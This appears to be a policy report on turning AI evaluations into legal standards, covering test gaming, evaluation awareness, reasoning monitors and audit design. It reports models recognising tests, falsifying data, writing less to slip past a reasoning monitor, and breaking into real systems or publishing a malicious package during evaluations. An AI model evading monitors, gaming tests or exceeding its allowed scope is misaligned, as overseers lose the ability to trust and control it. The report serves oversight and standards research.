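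Agent tasks leave more evidence than a list of answers. Reviewers can read what the agent did at each step, and a customer can see whether its code works in a real project. But new tasks are expensive to create, especially long ones.

### Human uplift trials

Uplift trials are harder to train for than question lists because the result depends on what people manage to do with the model's help. The model is also less likely to recognise the test, since it receives ordinary requests from real users. But if a developer knew which laboratory procedure the trial would use, it could train its model to be unhelpful with that procedure.

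A low result again benefits the developer, and a small trial makes one likely. Suppose 20% of people complete a task without the model and 40% complete it with the model's help. With 20 people in each group, the trial has less than a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 100 in each, the chance is more than 80%. A developer could run the smaller trial and truthfully report that it found no significant uplift.

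This weakness is easier to spot than poor elicitation, because an auditor can count participants and check the margin of error. A trial also comes closer than a quiz to measuring the outcome that matters, and OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion it drew from its question-based tests. However, large trials take too much time and money for developers to repeat them for every model.

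### Behavioural alignment tests

Alignment tests put a model in a situation where it could deceive its user, exceed its authority or break a rule, and record what it does. Their main weakness is evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often identified their purpose.

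Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra for three days before its release. According to the summary in OpenAI's report, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum reasoning, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

Astra behaved well in most of these tests. In one, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because of Astra's evaluation awareness and the short testing period. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment for this reason.

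However, some evidence suggests that a model can do better on a test for reasons other than noticing it. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer. If Astra had behaved better only because it noticed the test, the difference should have shrunk.

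That argument assumes a model that notices a test will mention it. Heidari and colleagues studied the internal activity of six smaller, openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to a "real user" and the other to an "AI evaluator", to find a pattern of activity that separated the two. They then tested the pattern on real conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. In each model's best layer, it ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers showed it.

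Benchmark questions differ from everyday conversations in style and subject, so the signal may partly reflect that difference. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, mentions of being tested generally became more common, which suggests the two are connected. Counting mentions therefore probably misses some cases of awareness, and a developer that trained its model not to mention tests would lower the count without solving the problem.

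Test awareness can also make a bad result ambiguous. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only two of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. In its reasoning, it often considered whether the environment was simulated. It may have attacked only because it thought the targets weren't real, in which case the test exaggerated the danger. However, in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

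New scenarios take fairly little effort to write, and OpenAI wrote several after it had finished training Astra, so the model couldn't have been trained on them. This deals with contamination but does much less about the model's awareness of being tested, because a model can recognise a kind of test without having seen that exact version.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second AI system can read it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring works less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

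OpenAI measured how well its models can control their written reasoning by asking them to follow an odd rule in it, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the correct answer.

In another experiment, the company told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra also learned that such a monitor existed, it wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks, a few of which contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also had access to the model's actions still caught every attack.

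Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave or hide something. The company found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be limited to tasks the model can do without writing much down. But the UK institute's results suggest that this group of tasks is growing. It estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination may have inflated the figure.

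OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. If so, this evaluation lost value before anyone made it a target. Making it a legal target could reduce its value much further, because a developer could train a model to leave incriminating words out of its reasoning without changing its conduct. For this reason, METR counted OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol as a reassuring safety practice.

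Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. A standard that banned training against the reasoning would help to protect it, but one that set a minimum readability score would give developers a reason to game the score. In a mildly encouraging result, OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning more revealing to a monitor, and the measured score didn't improve. The model couldn't fake a better result on request, though training might teach it to do so.

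### From commercial pressure to legal pressure

Almost all of this evidence comes from training or from competition for customers, and none of the studies isolates the effect of a legal requirement. They do show that choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating, that practice helps most on familiar attacks, and that models detect when someone is testing them. A law would give developers more reason to use some of these mechanisms.

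Using an evaluation as a compliance target could weaken some incentives to game it. Developers benefit from every extra point on a leaderboard, but a developer that already passes a compliance test easily gets no further compliance benefit from a higher score, so it has little reason to game the test. Fines for misleading reports would make selective reporting riskier.

For dangerous skills, legal pressure may even discourage developers from bringing out a model's full ability. OpenAI announced Astra's perfect ExploitBench score in its launch material because customers who defend computer networks want a capable model. If the same score triggered expensive duties, a developer in that market would have less reason to elicit the model's full ability. Developers have even less commercial reason to do so in biology, since no company wants to advertise how well its model helps with weapons. Good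 elicitation today is therefore weak evidence that developers would elicit as well under a law.

A direct study would need a second, secret measurement with no consequences for developers. A regulator could prepare pairs of similar tests, publish one test from each pair and keep the other secret, then make the published test compulsory in some pairs chosen at random. Suppose the average gap between published and secret scores grew from 2 points to 12 where the published test was compulsory, and from 2 to 7 where it was voluntary. Making the test compulsory would then account for about 5 of the 10 extra points. There are too few leading developers to randomise by company, and the measurements would have to start before the law took effect.

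For dangerous capabilities, the second measurement would come from an independent team that tests the same model with its refusals removed and has enough time to try different methods. If the developer's scores fell further below the team's after the law took effect, the law probably weakened the developer's elicitation.

### A tentative ordering

The table ranks the eight kinds of evaluation by how quickly they lose value, starting with the fastest. It assumes that a rule names the test, the developer runs it, and a bad result has serious consequences for the developer. For public benchmarks and agent tasks, it also assumes that the developer wants a high score. If a high score would trigger extra duties, these tests belong in the first row with the dangerous-capability tests.

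| Evaluation | Is the content public? | Is the convenient score honest? | Can the model recognise it? | What does a fresh version cost? | Can an outside outcome check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous-capability tests | Sometimes | No, weak effort gives a low score | Often | A lot, because experts write it | Hardly, before an attack |
| 2. Written reasoning | Little fixed content | No, saying less looks cleaner | Yes, if it knows of the monitor | Little, but it doesn't undo training | Partly, through actions |
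| 3. Fixed attack sets | Usually | Partly, since known holes get closed | Probably | Little | Yes, with new attacks |
| 4. Refusal tests | Often | Partly, if the test also counts needless refusals | Probably | Little, for a developer with many users | Yes, in real conversations |
| 5. Behavioural alignment tests | Sometimes | Only if behaviour carries over to real use | Often | Fairly little | Slowly, through incidents |
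| 6. Public benchmarks | Yes | Mostly, apart from contamination | Often, but it matters less | Varies widely | Partly, in use |
| 7. Agent tasks | Sometimes | Mostly, apart from cheating | Often | A lot | Yes, in real work |
| 8. Human uplift trials | Usually only the design | No, but auditors can spot a small trial | Less often | A great deal | Partly, since the trial measures what people achieve |

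The ordering gives most weight to whether the convenient score is accurate. Contamination affects a score only after some training, but weak elicitation can make a result misleading from the first day the evaluation is used. Weak elicitation is also not obvious from the score, whereas an auditor who suspects that a model has memorised a benchmark can test it with new questions.

The most certain part of the ranking is that published attack sets and refusal tests will lose value sooner than large uplift trials. The top two places are much less certain. Dangerous-capability tests would drop to around sixth if an independent team ran them on a version of the model that didn't refuse. Evaluations that rely on written reasoning might also keep their value longer than their rank suggests if models continue to need written reasoning for difficult tasks.

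Behavioural alignment tests are hard to rank because they may already have lost much of their value for the most capable models, as Apollo's reservations about Astra suggest. They could decline slowly from now on because they have less value left to lose. Uplift trials are ranked by reasoning alone, since none of the studies followed a trial that anyone was under pressure to pass.

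## Codified evaluations compared with evaluations chosen by developers

A compulsory test may still be better than the one developers would choose themselves, even if they game it. Where no rule names a test, the developer usually chooses one, runs it, interprets the result and decides whether to publish it. The developer can also drop the test before its next model, sometimes for good reasons, as when OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified. The main argument for codifying some methods now, while they are still immature, is that this arrangement works poorly.

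### Twelve safety policies

Many leading developers publish policies that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The design of such a test depends on whom the developer imagines misusing the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of these people from twelve developers' policies, as they stood in April 2026. For cyberattacks, the descriptions have little in common:

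| Developer | Attacker the policy describes |
|---|---|
| Magic | Someone at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, for example with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Microsoft | Anyone from a low-skilled person to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | "Professional hackers" and "unilateral actors" |
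| Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | No description |

The survey was a master's project, but it quotes the policies word for word, so readers can check it.

An evaluation's result can depend on what kind of attacker the developer assumes. Suppose a model succeeds at one step of an attack in 5% of attempts. An attacker who makes five attempts has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵), while one who makes 100 has more than a 99% chance. Two developers could therefore test the same model on the same task and truthfully report very different risks. Several policies commit developers to realistic tests without specifying how skilled or persistent the attacker is, so it is almost impossible to check whether developers have met that commitment.

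Zhang compares AI developers choosing their own evaluations with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where six agencies each chose what to measure. A study of those ratings found correlations between agencies of only 0.38 to 0.71. AI developers are less independent than those agencies because they rate their own products.

Some developers disclose much less. Zhang notes that MiniMax and DeepSeek have largely not described their threat actors in public, although they release models that cannot be withdrawn once downloaded. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even when outsiders assess a model using confidential information, the developer can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. If a report is late or missing, an outsider can't tell whether the developer skipped the test, hasn't finished it or disliked the result.

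The developer also decides what to do about an unclear result. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, after extensive tests, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The model was already publicly available. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but it decided for itself that the uncertainty was acceptable.

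### The same test, 20 points apart

Test software has changed other results besides GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. More than two dozen software packages can put a benchmark's questions to a model and grade the answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from evaluations with the same name can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting MMLU scores for the same Llama model and, after a long investigation, traced the conflict to different test software.

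Developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to see how they ran their evaluations. IBM and its partners have gathered about 230,000 evaluation results in a shared database called EveryEvalEver. Model providers had disclosed only 2% of the time which platform ran the model. They had disclosed settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, less than 25% of the time.

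When the team repeated tasks from an established leaderboard, HELM, the results mostly matched the official ones, and the team could trace the mismatches to faults in procedure. A standard could therefore remove much of the variation without naming a benchmark, by requiring developers to disclose the software and settings they used. EveryEvalEver already offers a format for such disclosures. It is voluntary and allows blank fields, but a blank field at least shows readers what the developer left out.

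### A commitment its author can rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy had reached version 3.1 by 2 April.

The change may have been sensible. If one company stops while its competitors continue, the world may be no safer, and a policy that its author can revise within weeks avoids ossification better than any standard. But the company decided when to remove a pledge that was supposed to restrain it. A committee can also weaken a rule, but it needs the agreement of members who don't all gain from the change.

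### A test environment open to the internet

Developers and their contractors also decide how to run a test safely. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, a company that examines models before release. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

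- In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to a database, and it didn't stop when it recognised that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

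OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Each developer had hired an outside tester, as good practice recommends, but four of them relied on the same supplier, which had roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

The preventive measures were fairly basic. Anthropic lists checking every possible route to the internet before a test, monitoring the logs during it and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* promises clearer documentation of each setup and a fresh check of fictional names before each run. It also says that testers typically have only 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, which leaves little time for checks that nobody requires.

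Checking the connection before the test would have been far more effective than sampling transcripts afterwards. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were involved, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them.

A written minimum procedure would have helped only if it required someone to try to reach the internet from the test machine and record what happened. Both companies believed the machines were offline, so both could have signed a form saying so. Irregular already had a practice of checking fictional names against real companies and websites, but it missed this name.

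A blanket ban on internet access would go too far. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as real attackers do. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. A useful rule here would require testers to set and state limits on internet use.

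Any such checklist would miss some failures. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating the summer's incidents as one repeated failure. The agents that reached Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown flaw, which no routine check of settings would have revealed. In another case, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 found benchmark answers on GitHub because the list of permitted websites was too broad.

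The public record of the Irregular incidents is poor. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks, with Google last. Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company's report gave no total for the incidents. The accounts are hard to reconcile, because Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario while Anthropic describes three different ones. A common reporting rule would have required a count, dates and causes in one place, where other testers could learn from them.

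### Does a floor become a ceiling?

A codified minimum is meant to raise the standards of the least careful developers. Critics reply that more careful developers will lower their standards to that minimum, much as software vendors settled for the C2 security rating.

Suppose five developers would voluntarily spend 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 days testing a model for a dangerous skill, for an average of 15.4 days. A rule then requires 15 days.

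| | Shortest test | Longest test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 days | 40 days | 15.4 days |
| Minimum of 15 days, and careful developers carry on as before | 15 days | 40 days | 21 days |
| Minimum of 15 days, and everyone does only that | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |

Even if the critics are completely right, the average testing time barely falls, and the developer that would have tested for two days now tests for 15. This is a good result if all five models are about equally dangerous, but a bad one if the developer that would have tested for 40 days has by far the most capable model. That is quite likely, since the companies with the most capable models can usually afford the most testing. A single minimum for everyone is therefore hard to defend. A minimum that rises with a model's abilities, or that refers to the state of the art as the EU's code of practice does, is much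 easier to defend.

The objection also assumes that developers who do little testing know how to do more, and some may not. Foucart and Li's *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation* cites research that treats standards as a source of written knowledge and best practice that companies learn from, as well as research warning that standards can restrict technological variety. For a small developer running its first red-teaming exercise, even a mediocre standard may be better than working out the method alone.

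The objection is strongest for named tests and pass marks. A requirement to disclose test settings or check a network connection gives developers little reason to drop better evaluations.

### Audits and invited evaluators

A minimum requirement can also give outsiders access that a developer might otherwise refuse. Illinois law places new audit duties on AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this.

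Voluntary evaluation can start sooner, and an embedded evaluator may see problems early enough to fix them. But a company can withdraw an invitation more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, and the history of Anthropic's pause pledge shows that such promises can change. A legal duty also reaches companies that would never volunteer.

Under either approach, much depends on what outside evaluators are allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and it has auditors get more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A law that required "an audit" without specifying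 a level could leave auditors relying mostly on what the company told them.

The proposal would standardise the audit process but let auditors choose their own methods and metrics. Their conclusions would lapse automatically once key assumptions no longer held. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a practice that weakened the Common Criteria. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. They admit that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

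Buyers already have reason to ask what an outside assessment covers. In October 2026, BSI launched three AI assessment schemes. One tests how well a finished application performs, another examines how a company manages a product's risks, and the third helps makers of biometric systems prepare for the EU's formal assessment. Biometric Update cautions in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that such services aren't interchangeable. A customer who sees only the word "certified" could easily assume they are.

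Giving evaluators access also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that in one of its security incidents in 2026, someone stole a key for using public AI models. To the best of METR's knowledge, nobody obtained its most sensitive data, but evaluators may hold keys to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. Any rule that gives outside evaluators such access should also set security requirements for them.

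### What economists have found

Many of the arguments about early standards are really about innovation, and here economists have some evidence. Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, used a German survey of companies to study innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a company gets for its effort. The results depended on how uncertain the market was:

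| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

The study's findings favour writing standards early and holding back on regulation when a market is very uncertain, as the AI market is. It is unclear whether the findings on standards or those on regulation apply to a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, because companies write much of it and the law then rewards those that follow it. The study also covered companies' innovation in general, not the methods for testing their products, and a standard could help companies innovate while freezing a bad test. The findings do suggest caution about putting a specific test into a statute, because that would be regulation in an uncertain market.

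Other research is also inconclusive. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam (2025), in *Standards and Innovation*, reviewed the evidence and found fairly consistent support for the view that standards encourage gradual improvement, but also concern that they discourage radical change. For AI evaluation, this could mean better versions of existing benchmarks and fewer new kinds of test. The review is inconsistent about fast-changing markets. The researchers warn in their summary that standards may reduce efficiency there, but later write, citing Blind and colleagues, that standards help companies cope with uncertainty. Most of the research they reviewed also covers mature industries, and AI is not a mature industry.

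Evidence on AI standards is even thinner. Lane's 2026 report, which NIST published without necessarily endorsing, finds no formal or shared method for measuring how the development of AI standards affects innovation and trust. An earlier draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), quotes NIST's observation that most standards bodies don't track the impact of their standards after completing them. So neither supporters nor critics of early codification have a good measurement of what it achieves.

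Part of this gap would be easy to close. Lane suggests comparing companies before and after a standard appears, and comparing adopters with similar companies that don't adopt it. Comparing all adopters with all non-adopters would mislead, because companies that help write a standard or adopt it early tend to differ from the rest. AI standards usually arrive after the technology is in use, which gives researchers time to record a baseline. For example, they could measure how much laboratories' scores differ now for the same model and benchmark, then repeat the measurement after a reporting standard takes effect. If the differences didn't shrink, the committee would have a good reason to rewrite the standard.

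### If incumbents write the tests

Critics also expect large AI companies to steer standards committees towards tests that suit them. One reply is that without a standard, each company writes its own test and nobody else has a say in it. Existing evaluation practice already favours large companies. In IBM Research's account of the EveryEvalEver data, five companies accounted for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated AI systems.

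This reply works better for safety than for competition. A standard written by the largest companies could bind all their competitors, whereas a company's private test binds only that company. In a working paper for the innovation foundation Nesta, Blind concludes that standards promote innovation under certain conditions, including an open standardisation process. The EU's AI committee keeps its drafts confidential and does not publish its minutes, which is a weakness by that measure.

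A standard that covers only disclosure also gives large companies less to exploit than one that names a benchmark or a pass mark. Smaller developers would still find some requirements expensive, but letting them reuse verified results would help. The EveryEvalEver team estimates that reproducing the results in its database could cost up to $370,000, excluding the more expensive tests of agents and reasoning models.

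## What keeps codified methods current

A committee that writes an AI test into a rule can also write down how the test will change. The older regimes mostly did this only after the test had become a problem.

### The eight cases side by side

The table covers the four older testing regimes and the four attempts to codify AI evaluation. The two car tests have separate rows because they turned out very differently.

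| Case | What was fixed | Who could change it | What triggered revision | How long replacement took | What a company lost by using a better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security ratings | Classes of features, later levels of checking | The US Defense Department, later the member governments | Networks, foreign schemes and doubts about the benefits | About 15 years from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria | The rating that government buyers asked for |
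| FIPS 140 | Requirements for modules, and the exact version certified | NIST, with the Commerce Secretary's approval | A review due every five years | 18 years, plus seven to retire the old certificates | Its certificate, until revalidation |
| OECD toxicity tests | Step-by-step animal tests | OECD members, by agreement | Validated alternatives, after public campaigns | Ten years for the LD50 test, counted from the first alternative | Guaranteed acceptance abroad |
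| European fuel test | Driving pattern and test conditions | The EU | No set trigger | Eight years from the start of work | Flattering official figures, and the tax advantages they brought |
| Euro NCAP | Crash tests and scoring | Its members | A published timetable, saturation and accident research | Usually two to five years | Money spent on safety that earned no stars |
| EU harmonised standards | Mostly processes so far, possibly some metrics | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission through citation | A request, an objection or the committee's own decision | Not yet known | The presumption of conformity |
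| EU code of practice | Duties and four risks, but no named tests | The Commission | A review at least every two years | Not yet known | Little, if it can justify the method |
| Guidance from NIST and the AI institutes | Practices for running benchmarks | The institutes that publish it | The institutes' own judgement | Not yet known | Nothing, unless a contract or insurer requires the guidance |
| ISO/IEC red-teaming projects | Probably goals, scope and reporting | National members of ISO and IEC | A review within three years of publication | Not yet published | Nothing, unless a contract or law refers to them |

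In the four slow cases, a company that used a better method lost a benefit that the law or a large buyer had tied to the old one. Euro NCAP's stars carried no legal rights, and its tests changed every few years. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but harmonised standards look most like the slow ones, because a company that departs from a harmonised standard loses the presumption of conformity.

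### Annexes and expiry dates

A standard can state a duty in its main text and list the accepted tests in an annex that a smaller group updates separately. The OECD's system works roughly like this, but its members have added far more tests than they have deleted. An annex therefore also needs a way to remove entries.

A revised annex to an EU standard would have no legal effect until the Commission cited it. Separating annexes from the main text would therefore save little time unless the Commission had a faster procedure for them.

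Expiry dates make it easier to remove a test. Normally the old test stays in force when a committee can't agree, but a test with an expiry date lapses unless members vote to renew it.

FIPS 140 shows how to phase out old rules, and what can go wrong. According to Encryption Consulting, the programme stopped taking most new modules under FIPS 140-2 in September 2021, but gave vendors that already had a laboratory contract until April 2022. Ivezic reports in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026) that NIST then retired the old certificates on schedule, while hundreds of newer modules were still waiting for theirs. An expiry date for an AI test should therefore come with a fallback, such as open-ended testing by a qualified team, in case the test's replacement isn't ready.

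### Accepting a better method

A company with a better test needs a way to get it the same legal protection as the codified method. Deciding what counts as better is hard. Validators judged new eye tests by how well they matched the rabbit test, which held back any method that was more accurate than the rabbit test itself.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose experts have got each of 20 models to do a dangerous task. The listed test identifies ten of them, and a new test identifies 16, including the same ten. The two tests agree on 14 models, or 70%, so a rule requiring 90% agreement would reject the new test, even though it correctly identifies 80% of the models and the listed test only 50%. The regulator would also need to test some models without the ability, to check for false alarms.

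In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want separate validation institutions to study evaluation methods. They argue that a method's credibility should depend on evidence of what it can measure, not only on how many people use it. US guidance on licensing nuclear reactors similarly calls for comparing computer predictions of accidents with experimental data.

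The regulator also needs a deadline for its decision. If a reply takes a year, most companies will keep running the listed test.

### Fresh questions and quick repairs

Unseen test material makes a test harder to game without changing the procedure. NIST uses private datasets in its AITE programme, Euro NCAP buys cars anonymously, and IIHS chose at random which side of the car to test for roof strength. The material still needs replacing when it becomes too easy, as happened with FrontierMath even though it was kept secret. The test's maintainer could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could check the answers for errors.

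Kalkar and colleagues also propose that, where feasible, an accredited body insert simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them. This would show whether people who do well in a formal examination are equally careful on a normal day.

Rules also need a quick way to approve repairs, but approval doesn't always get the repair to users. Hurst points out that if a manufacturer has built OpenSSL into its own product, its customers have to wait for a new version of that product even after OpenSSL has its certificate. AI developers that run models on their own servers avoid most of this delay.

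Frequent model updates make reassessment difficult. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies and want evaluators to reassess updated versions. Few evaluators could manage six full evaluations a year for every developer. A lighter process could let a developer release a safety fix at once, then repeat the tests that the fix might affect and a random selection of the others. The random selection is needed because training that corrects one behaviour can change others.

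### Money and evidence

Tests need people to maintain them, and the FIPS 140 programme has too few. According to NIST, the programme has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which more than 1,000 are active. Lawlor put its staff at about 15. Even after a laboratory has paid the review fee, NIST assigns the report to a reviewer only "as resources become available".

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies be required to pay into a fund, and that an independent administrator choose evaluators and pay them from it. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. One of the AI fund's five accounts would pay for shared methods and training, and another would cover repeat tests and responses to incidents. A separate budget for methods is sensible, because urgent evaluations could otherwise use up all the money.

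The people who maintain a test also have to find out when it fails, as IIHS did with its passenger-side crashes. An AI standard could list in advance the evidence that counts as failure:

- An audit finds faults in more than a set share of the tasks.
- Models score much better on published questions than on secret ones.
- An incident occurs that the test should have predicted.

Any of these should suspend the test automatically, because a duty to review it could end with no change. Kalkar and colleagues add that a method can prove invalid even if the AI system hasn't changed, because new evidence may reveal behaviour that the method missed. They don't say how often to check for this.

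### Revise quickly or stay vague

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe a trade-off that every AI standard faces. If its requirements are specific, the committee has to revise them as fast as the technology changes. If they are abstract, with phrases such as "best practices", they last longer but give companies and auditors little guidance. The researchers compare four documents, using hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) as an example:

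| Document | First released | Revision | Technical detail | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Probably every five years | Little or none | No mention, but companies must define and document their own checks |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | Every few years | Moderate | Recommended safeguards |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | 2025 | Unknown | Detailed | A general control on invalid outputs |
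| AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | 2025 | Every quarter | Detailed | Specific safeguards, and an outside test that the product must pass |

Three of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. They disclose this and concede that their standard is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". The standard is also too new for anyone to know whether quarterly revision improves its tests.

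The EU's code of practice sets a relatively abstract requirement through its state-of-the-art clause. A layered standard can reduce the trade-off between abstract and specific requirements by keeping the duty stable while the test changes.

### One requirement, drafted three ways

Suppose a committee wants developers to test whether a model can attack computer networks. It has a benchmark of 500 tasks, here called NetTest, and wants extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 75% of them. The name and all the figures are invented.

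A rigid draft could read: "The developer shall run NetTest version 1. If the model solves at least 375 of the 500 tasks, the developer shall apply the safeguards in section 8."

An abstract draft could read: "The developer shall assess the model's ability to attack networks using state-of-the-art methods, and shall apply appropriate safeguards."

A layered draft needs three parts:

- Main text: "The developer shall test whether the model can attack a realistic network, using a test in Annex A or one that the maintaining body has accepted as at least as good. It shall report the software, the number of attempts and the methods of elicitation. If the result reaches the level in Annex A, it shall apply the safeguards in section 8."
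- Annex A: "NetTest version 1. Level: 75% of valid tasks. This entry expires after 12 months unless the maintaining body renews it."
- Suspension rule: "If an audit finds faults in more than 5% of a test's tasks, the maintaining body shall suspend the test within 30 days. If Annex A contains no other suitable test, an independent team shall test the model for at least ten days, and any successful attack by the model counts as reaching the level."

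Some months later, an audit finds that 150 of the 500 tasks are impossible. No model can solve more than 350, so the rigid rule can never trigger the safeguards, however dangerous the model. One model on the market has solved 300 tasks, which is 86% of the valid ones, though its score of 60% on the full set had looked safe.

| Draft | What the developer must do now | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
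| Rigid | Keep running the faulty test until the committee revises the standard | Whether the developer ran it and counted correctly |
| Abstract | Probably change tests, though it can argue that NetTest is still widely used | Whether the choice was reasonable, on which auditors may disagree |
| Layered | Use another accepted test or bring in the independent team | Whether it did so, and whether the result reached the level |

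The layered draft still lacks a rule for models already on the market. The committee could require developers to rescore their old results without the faulty tasks. The developer of the model that solved 300 tasks would then discover that it should have applied the safeguards from the start.

This draft also depends heavily on the maintaining body. If the body is slow or short of money, entries will expire without replacements, and developers will have to pay for the independent team each time.

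### A European task force

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, proposed a body that could maintain such an annex. Independent researchers would publish standards for evaluating general-purpose models and update them, for example, every 12 months or after a qualified alert. The alerts would matter more than the annual update, since OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted only five months. The task force would also identify evaluations for which standards wouldn't improve safety, which could stop a committee from codifying a method just because it's possible.

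Under the proposal, either the AI Act's scientific panel or its advisory forum could choose the tests. The panel is open only to people independent of industry, while the forum could include industry experts and already has CEN as a permanent member. The panel seems the better choice, because companies could still send comments but wouldn't help choose the tests they face.

The task force would also approve outside evaluators and audit their methods and results, which is a lot of power for one body. Kalkar and colleagues argue that those who set the rules shouldn't apply them, and a task force that had chosen a test might be slow to admit the test had failed.

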